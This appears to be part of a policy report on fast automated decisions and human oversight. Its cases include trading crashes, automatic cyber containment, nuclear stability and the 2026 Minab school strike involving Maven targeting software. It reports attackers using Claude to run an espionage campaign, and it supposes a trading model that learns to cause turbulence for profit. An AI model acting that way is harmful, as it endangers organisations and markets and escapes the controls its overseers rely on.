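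Financial authorities have begun to examine this problem in trading. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (October 2024) found that AI had featured in more than half of new patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19 per cent in 2017. Patents indicate firms' interest in AI but do not show whether they use it. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms described only 2 per cent of their AI uses as fully autonomous. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so the share in fast trading could be higher.

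The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) describes two main ways in which learned models could make markets less stable. If many firms rely on similar models or data, they may hold similar investments and sell them at the same time. A model might also learn that it makes more money in turbulent markets and begin to trade in ways that cause turbulence. A limit on losses would not stop that model, because it would be making a profit. The Bank does not attribute any past crash to such a model.

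### Automatic containment in computer security

Security teams face the same problem when an intruder gets into a computer. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another. Its *Global Threat Report* (2025) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds. Suppose a team needs 10 minutes to notice an alert, 20 to investigate, 5 to decide and 5 to disconnect the computer. It would stop an intruder of average speed with 8 minutes to spare, but would be far too late to stop the fastest.

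Security software can therefore disconnect a computer or lock an account by itself. The decision rule for striking a possible launcher applies here. Software should act if the probability of an attack exceeds *H* / (*H* + *L*), where *H* is now the cost of disconnecting a healthy computer and *L* the cost of letting an attack spread. If a wrongly disconnected laptop costs $200 and a spreading attack $200,000, software should act once the probability exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the computer runs a factory and stopping it costs $100,000, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. A company can reasonably automate containment for laptops and still require a person to approve it for the factory computer.

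Automatic protection can cause outages. In April 2010 a faulty update led McAfee's antivirus software to mistake an essential Windows XP file for a virus and quarantine it. Computers around the world lost their network connections or kept restarting. The error spread quickly because every copy of the program received the same update. An attacker who knows what triggers containment could also set it off deliberately, making a company disconnect its own computers.

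Attackers are automating too. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few key decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that did not work. This is the company's own account of the misuse of its product, but if it is broadly right, the attackers were also supervising a fast system, and its mistakes slowed them down.

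### The Flash Crash of May 2010

Knight's staff had to stop only their own system. When several firms' programs react to one another, stopping one may not be enough.

On 6 May 2010, US markets had been nervous all day because of economic news from Europe. That afternoon, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures linked to the S&P 500 index. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, puts their value at more than $4 billion in *Crash Cart* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

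Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), compares this to a game of hot potato. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Their resales counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

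*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) models this feedback. In a simplified version, let *V* be the ordinary volume per minute, *v* the number of contracts the algorithm sold in the last minute, and *N* the number of extra trades that each of those contracts causes. The algorithm's next sale is then

0.09 × (*V* + *Nv*).

If ordinary volume is 10,000 contracts a minute and none of the contracts the algorithm sells are resold, it sells 900 a minute. If each is resold five times, its sales climb towards about 1,640 a minute, and if each is resold ten times, towards 9,000. Above about 11 resales per contract, sales under the formula would keep growing until the order was filled or buyers ran out.

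The fall spread from futures to shares because firms that had bought futures protected themselves by selling the matching shares. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) explains that many firms' systems stopped trading automatically when the sudden price change triggered their risk limits. This made sense for each firm but removed buyers from the market, while some fast traders carried on because their algorithms still predicted a profit. People trying to follow events also had outdated information. ForexLive (2010) reports that from 2:44 pm, New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent during the crash, which lasted 36 minutes.

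At 2:45 pm, the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to recover, although some shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. Five seconds was too short for anyone to analyse the crash, but the pause interrupted the resales and gave traders a chance to enter new orders.

The fast traders did not start the crash, but research cited in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) found that they made it worse by passing the contracts around. No firm could have discovered this by testing only its own program. *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability* (2020) warns that feedback between trading programs can exist long before it becomes strong enough to notice.

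Speed can also hurt fast traders. *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013) models two traders selling the same asset. Trading more often can raise costs for both, because each has to guard against the other exploiting its sales. In the model, a charge on each trade can leave both traders better off. An exchange or a government could impose such a charge on everyone in its market, but two hostile armies have no common authority that could impose one on them.

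### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, applied the idea to combat in *Army of None* (2018). In a "flash war", autonomous weapons on opposing sides would react to one another and escalate a conflict before people could intervene. For example, a drone might mistake a fishing boat for a warship and switch on its targeting radar. A rival drone might detect the radar and jam it, and the first drone's software might then treat the jamming as an attack and fire. Both programs would have followed their rules, and the exchange may be over before either government knows about it.

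The analogy captures the danger of two systems that nobody has tested together, but it fails on how to stop them, because all traders in a market answer to the same exchanges and regulators. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange where the E-Mini trades, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a 20 per cent fall in the S&P 500 ends the day's trading in both US shares and share-index futures. Its *Velocity Logic* describes a quicker control, which can pause trading in a single contract when its price moves too far too fast.

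A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no equivalent body can halt both sides of a military conflict. A military that pauses its automated systems alone may lose ships, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to pause first. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the Flash Crash, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. And traders can all see trouble in a falling price, while militaries hide how their systems react.

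War also has delays that markets lack. A ship takes hours to cross a sea and a missile takes minutes to reach a distant target, which may leave time for a telephone call. Jamming and cyberattacks have no such delay. A government can also choose not to retaliate after an exchange between drones, particularly if nobody has died. A flash war is therefore most likely where weapons are close together and are allowed to fire without human approval.

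### Nuclear crises and confidence in retaliation

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the nuclear danger from AI depends largely on how confident governments are in their second-strike forces, the weapons they could still use after a nuclear attack. A government that expects its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real, while one that fears losing everything in the first attack may think it has only minutes and be more willing to let software detect, decide or even launch. Secure forces therefore make *T* longer in the condition for a stop control.

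Horowitz mainly contrasts the United States with Russia. An American general said in 2016 that he wanted people on board the new B-21 bomber, particularly for its nuclear mission. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, although how close it is to deployment is uncertain. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted to automate, because they regard their nuclear forces as vulnerable.

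AI could itself weaken that confidence. Drones and undersea sensors might help an enemy track mobile missile launchers and submarines, which countries rely on because they are hard to find. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. A launcher can move before a weapon arrives, and small underwater drones have limited power and trouble communicating. But a government that believes its submarines are exposed may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

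There are also reasons for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over nuclear use. Software that detects a launch sooner could give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz therefore worries about too little trust in software as well as too much. He expects people to trust many technologies too much at first and too little later, when officers might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

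His example of excessive trust is less convincing. He describes the Air France pilots as trusting their autopilot over their own judgement, but it had switched itself off before they stalled the aircraft, so the crash illustrates confusion and lost skill better than excessive trust.

The comparison between the United States and Russia can't establish Horowitz's main claim. He also expects autocrats to prefer machines because they distrust their soldiers, and Russia's choices could reflect that distrust as much as fear that its missiles would be destroyed. Secure submarines don't remove time pressure, since the United States still keeps land-based missiles that it could launch on warning of an attack. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

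Horowitz proposes that nuclear powers agree to keep people in control of launch decisions and that armies share information about incidents involving autonomous systems. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that countries with less secure forces may be least willing to accept such limits, because they may see an automatic response as their best protection against a first strike.

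## How one error passes through the whole cycle

Armed forces and companies usually put several checks between a first detection and an action, so that a later reviewer can catch what an earlier one missed. This works better when the reviewers miss different things.

### What three checks are worth

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 per cent of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in a database that all three consult. All three then miss about 5 per cent of errors, 50 times as many as before, and almost all of these misses come from the shared cause.

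Reliability engineers have a simple formula for such common-cause errors. Let *q* be the share of errors that each check misses, *b* the share of those misses that have a common cause, and *n* the number of checks. The share of errors that gets past every check is roughly

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ.

Adding checks shrinks only the second term. The table assumes that each check misses 10 per cent of errors.

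| Share of misses with a common cause | One check | Two checks | Three checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A tenth | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A weaker check that uses different information can therefore catch more of the remaining errors than another good reviewer. If half of the misses have a common cause, adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind still leaves about 5 per cent of errors undetected. Instead adding someone who catches only 40 per cent of errors, but works from an entirely separate source such as a current street map, cuts that to 3 per cent.

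Reviewers who read the same screen are not independent, even if they have different jobs. If the screen shows a school as a naval headquarters, a lawyer will ask whether the law permits an attack on a naval headquarters, and she can answer correctly without protecting anyone in the school. The officer who picks the weapon will choose one that suits the building's walls, whoever is inside. Reviewers also see that colleagues have already approved the target, which gives them less reason to doubt it.

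Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated entries. If the three checks are independent, a force would strike one of those 20 about once in 50 campaigns of this size. If half of the checks' misses have a common cause, it would strike one per campaign on average. In both cases the commander sees three approvals and cannot tell from them how reliable they are.

### The strike on the school at Minab

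On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. The fullest account is a Bloomberg reconstruction, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the investigation. Other newspapers quote unnamed people who knew about the strike or about targeting in general but may not have seen the findings.

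Satellite images that anyone can buy show how the site changed. The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to the following months. Amnesty International, cited by Livingstone, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school was still inside the same outer wall as the base, so an analyst who looked only at the outline would have seen one compound.

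At least one American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Albergotti's sources had said in March that analysts missed the changes. The later account is worse for the military, because somebody had seen the changes and the information did not reach the people who choose targets.

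According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency was probably responsible for this site.

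The New York Times reported that targeting staff relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But images from about 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground, since the 2018 image does. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or the staff may not have recognised the building as a school.

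In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Officials involved in the investigation said that this left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express reports that staff had days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets after negotiations collapsed. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it ended up among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

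According to the same officials, some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, though it has since added such a check. If the officials are right, staff were counting on a check that did not exist, and some may have reviewed the intelligence less carefully as a result.

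A separate team at Central Command used to examine the risk to civilians by mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Its specialists were the closest the process had to reviewers with a separate source of information. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and planners also chose not to involve it, so nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. Such a review was customary but not required, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the target.

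The site then went through the usual sequence of analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators reportedly found that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. It is not publicly known who gave the final approval, which normally falls to a three-star commander or someone more senior. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step that checks the intelligence behind a target. Three people told the Post that older targets may not have had a fresh review. However, a former intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

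Even the time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons died, told the Post that he reached the school at around 11:20, after a call asking parents to fetch their children, and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

Cohen (2026) reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, within a week, the first stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible for the attack. According to Hindustan Times, a UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. Published death tolls for the attack differ.

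| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The Washington Post, March | At least 175 |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Livingstone, March | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen, July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
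| UN mission, in Hindustan Times, September | More than 150 |

The number 168 is the total in one row and the number of children alone in another, so somebody may have mislabelled it. The lower figures begin with "more than" or "at least", so they don't necessarily contradict the higher ones.

### Human error or too much trust in software

Albergotti, relying largely on former military officials, blames the people who gather intelligence and build the target lists. This explains where the error came from, since the entry was already wrong in 2019, when an analyst noticed the changes, and the error did not require software to misread an image.

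He also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. That is true only if somebody has set up the software to search the internet for every target. Maven worked with the wrong entry, and no published account mentions a warning from it.

According to the officials in Bloomberg's account, the staff missed the error in the final days because they had more than 1,000 targets, little time and a system they believed would catch outdated intelligence. They may have overlooked the school because the software raised no alert. The aircraft experiment could not measure this kind of mistake.

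Both accounts come from people with a stake in the explanation. Former officers may want to protect a technology they helped introduce, and they spoke before the investigators submitted their report in April. The officials in the later account may prefer to blame software and staff cuts rather than colleagues. They also did not say how many people had expected Maven to flag stale entries, or whether any of those people handled this target.

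Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, points to a shortage of targeting staff, an explanation that does not depend on how well the software worked. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. With or without Maven, a headquarters short of experienced staff has fewer people able to question an old entry.

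The same failure can happen without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. The CIA had miscalculated the agency's position, and the databases used to check the target still showed the embassy at its former address. The reviewers were in effect comparing one mistaken record with another. China rejected this explanation, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, admitted to Congress that the checks had been circular.

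Software can make such errors more frequent by allowing a force to strike more targets. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a civilian building that every check has missed. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit such a building about once every 20 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit one a day on average, even though its checks are no worse. To keep mistaken strikes at one every 20 days, it would have to cut the error rate to one in 20,000.

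### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether targeting software raises or lowers civilian deaths overall. To examine a longer record, Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's software arrived at Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

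| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

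The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true share had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still appear roughly one time in four. The number of strikes rose far too much for chance to be a plausible explanation, but the increase has other possible causes.

The most obvious explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed this requirement and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Donald Bolduc, a retired general, told Amnesty that the criteria for a lawful target had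 been reduced to age, sex, location and closeness to the armed group al-Shabaab, according to The Intercept (2019). If he was right, the new rules alone could account for many more strikes and more civilian deaths.

The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes old and new rules. A better comparison would start when the rules changed and look for a further jump in December 2017. Shabibi's totals can't be used for this, and the military has not disclosed which strikes used the software. More strikes would also be consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster.

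The death toll also depends on who counted and how. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, but the minimums of 25 and 79 for these four years add up to 104, more than the low end of that range. The older range covers only declared or likely American actions, while the new analysis counts alleged ones, which may explain the difference. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the US military acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia.

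Manson reports that early Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. But engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the models may have been more accurate there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. This suggests that the team felt freer to experiment there, but it is not evidence that the experiments caused a particular death.

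The Somali figures also don't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement in accuracy.

### When mistakes return as data

In Boyd's diagram, the result of an action returns as a new observation. This is how a person finds out that an earlier judgement was wrong, provided somebody establishes what actually happened.

The first stages of an American damage assessment cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target and how much damage it caused. By that measure, the Minab strike had succeeded. In a third stage, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to judge the strike's actual effects. Three unnamed sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The sources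 also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, which commanders still striking Iran could have used to avoid similar mistakes.

The public has had even less to learn from. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. At Minab, parents and journalists soon established that the missiles had hit a school. If the missiles had hit a remote building with no witnesses, the record might have listed it as a destroyed Guard facility, and the next analyst would have had no reason to doubt that.

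Engineers can also use such records to train or test a model. There is no published account of anyone training Maven on mistaken strikes, but the launcher example shows what could happen. If engineers treat all the analyst's confirmations at the medium threshold as correct, about 25 of the 111 images labelled "launcher" will show something else. If most of those are long lorries carrying tubes, the retrained model will give such lorries higher scores and send her more of the alerts she is worst at rejecting. If engineers label every unflagged object "not a launcher", the model will learn to miss launchers similar to the ten that the software missed.

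Testing the model against the same records would hide the problem. Every launcher in them was first identified through a software alert, so the software would appear to have found them all. Engineers need a sample of images that people have searched without the software's help, and evidence from other sources about what the objects were.

Random labelling mistakes do less harm than mistakes with a common cause, because a model with enough examples can partly average out the random ones. Mistakes with a common cause skew the labels in the same direction, so more examples make the model more consistent without making it more accurate.

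The same thing can happen at a bank. The card issuer's model in the earlier example flagged 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments. Suppose 2 per cent of the honest customers don't answer the bank's message, and the bank records their payments as fraud. About 200 honest payments would then make up 18 per cent of the payments recorded as fraud. Many of these customers may be travelling without a phone connection. The next model, trained on these records, would flag more payments from abroad, so the bank would block more travellers and more of its messages would go unanswered.

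A bank can limit this by recording unanswered cases separately from proven fraud. It can also approve a small random sample of the less risky payments that its model would have blocked, and see which ones customers dispute. Each mistake in that sample costs the bank a limited amount of money. An army cannot test its target list by striking a random sample of doubtful buildings, so it has to examine them in other ways.

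People also use past approvals as evidence. Several reviews of the Minab building left its entry unchanged. If the database showed the date of the latest review but not what the reviewer had checked, a later officer could reasonably have thought that someone had recently confirmed the building's use. The officer would have learned more from an entry reading "coordinates checked, use of building not checked".

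Removing a mistake from later data also requires knowing where it came from. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that the US military acknowledged carrying out with help from AI. After the strikes, which took place in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI. Maven's data tags may preserve a record of which detection, if any, led to the strike. Without that record, engineers could not trace the strike to a detection if they wanted to exclude it from a training set.

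## What human oversight remains in rules and in practice

American policy on human control is strictest for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. At Minab, people approved a target that software had only helped to prepare, so the policy's main safeguard, a review by senior officials, did not apply. Financial rules go further in one respect by requiring automatic limits that work even when nobody is watching.

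### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The design of an autonomous weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

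That phrase doesn't require a human in the loop. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, cites the Congressional Research Service's reading that the phrase refers to broader decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". A commander who sends a drone to attack radars in a certain valley for an hour may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody approves each attack.

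| How the system works | Main Pentagon rule | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a target and a person orders the strike | Apparently a 2024 national security memorandum | No |
| A weapon attacks targets that an operator selected | Directive 3000.09 | No |
| A supervised defence system fires at incoming missiles by itself | Directive 3000.09 | Exempt |
| A drone searches for targets and attacks them by itself | Directive 3000.09 | Required, unless waived |

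Maven falls in the top row when it suggests targets. The memorandum requires testing, impact assessments and operator training for "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a terrorist. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. The agency doesn't have to tell Congress or the public which systems it uses. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to change the memorandum. The laws of war still apply, including the duty to take precautions to protect civilians.

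Toh and Ayoub want the directive to set a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing. Kahn defends the directive's flexible wording because it covers many kinds of system and makes clear that people remain responsible for autonomous ones. Both have a point. Requiring approval for every launch would be unworkable for a Patriot crew under missile attack, but wording broad enough to cover every weapon doesn't help an officer judge whether 20 seconds of review is enough.

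The senior review has had little visible effect. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever required the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. This may only mean that the military's systems were semi-autonomous or exempt. Senior officials can also waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to report such waivers to Congress's defence committees.

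The 2023 version, still in force when Toh and Ayoub described it in March 2026, also changed the standard for testing. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures, and now they must "provide sufficient confidence" that it is. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can rule out failure, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. Hegseth has meanwhile halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of 268 major systems and ended its contractor support.

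### The 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. In it, he called for models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use and told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. Under such a contract, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit how the military uses a model, and the Pentagon can change or waive those policies.

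Anthropic, whose Claude model was already running in Maven, refused such terms. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the company objected to two possible uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Metz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

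On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record justifying these steps "slim". Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the two cases had opposite results.

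In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was invalid under one of the laws and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

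The appeals court based its reasoning on reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. It held that the law covers such a risk even if the supplier means no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

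In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic and wrote that Hegseth had announced the decision first and supplied the reasons later. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

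The Pentagon's worry is serious, because a staff that plans around a model needs to know that the model will work. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and the "any lawful use" wording removes one of the supplier's ways to act on that knowledge. Neither of Anthropic's two conditions would have prevented the strike at Minab, where people approved the target. The lawsuits concern who may limit a model's use and don't settle how carefully an officer must check its recommendations.

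### Talks at the United Nations

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of government experts met in March and around the start of September 2026 to finish a draft, known as the rolling text, before the treaty's review conference in November. The group can only make recommendations, and it works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

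Support for regulation is broad. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on autonomous weapons. But the draft defines an autonomous weapon much as Directive 3000.09 does: one that identifies or selects a target and attacks it without human intervention. A treaty based on that definition would not cover software that recommends a target to an officer. Kahn notes that the draft does refer to automation bias, as does a separate political declaration on military AI, which is not legally binding.

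### Trading limits and the EU's AI Act

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires a broker to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The broker's systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that appear mistaken or duplicated. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight Capital was subject to the rule when its system failed in 2012, yet it had not connected its limits to any system that could reject orders.

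EU rules that took effect in 2018 are more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages it sends. It needs a control that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever operates that control. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, or less than $1 million in five seconds, so a prompt response to such an alert could have prevented most of the loss. But an alert doesn't stop orders by itself, and Knight's staff had already overlooked the warning emails that morning.

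Another EU requirement fits Knight's failure better. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, or nearly 19,000 per order. A cap of 1,000 trades per order would have stopped Knight's system at 212,000 trades, about 5 per cent of the total. Somebody still has to choose the cap, and a cap of 20,000 might never have stopped the system.

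Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, two competent people must separately confirm it. This rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

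The article does not cover most of the systems described so far. The AI Act does not apply to software used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses does not include trading algorithms, and its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. For many uses on the list, such as recruitment, the EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

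Compliance with Article 14 is also harder to test than compliance with the trading rules. A regulator can measure whether an alert arrived within five seconds, but the article sets no minimum review time or share of mistakes that overseers must catch. It requires designers to help people stay aware of automation bias, although the studies of cadets and the public did not show that awareness makes people better at rejecting wrong advice.

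### Approval without enough people to check

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments and the accounts of hurried reviews support that warning. But the five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university, so the hearing did not test the Pentagon's position.

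The number of staff who look for civilians near a target has fallen sharply. ProPublica reports that about 200 people once worked on reducing civilian harm across the US military, and that former staff estimate the loss at around 90 per cent. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) cites an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. ProPublica puts the earlier number at roughly 30.

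Reports of the size of Central Command's team also differ. In March, ProPublica reported that "a handful" of the posts cut from the command's ten-person team had been refilled for the war with Iran. In July, The Intercept reported that the team had one member, citing the command's chief, Admiral Cooper.

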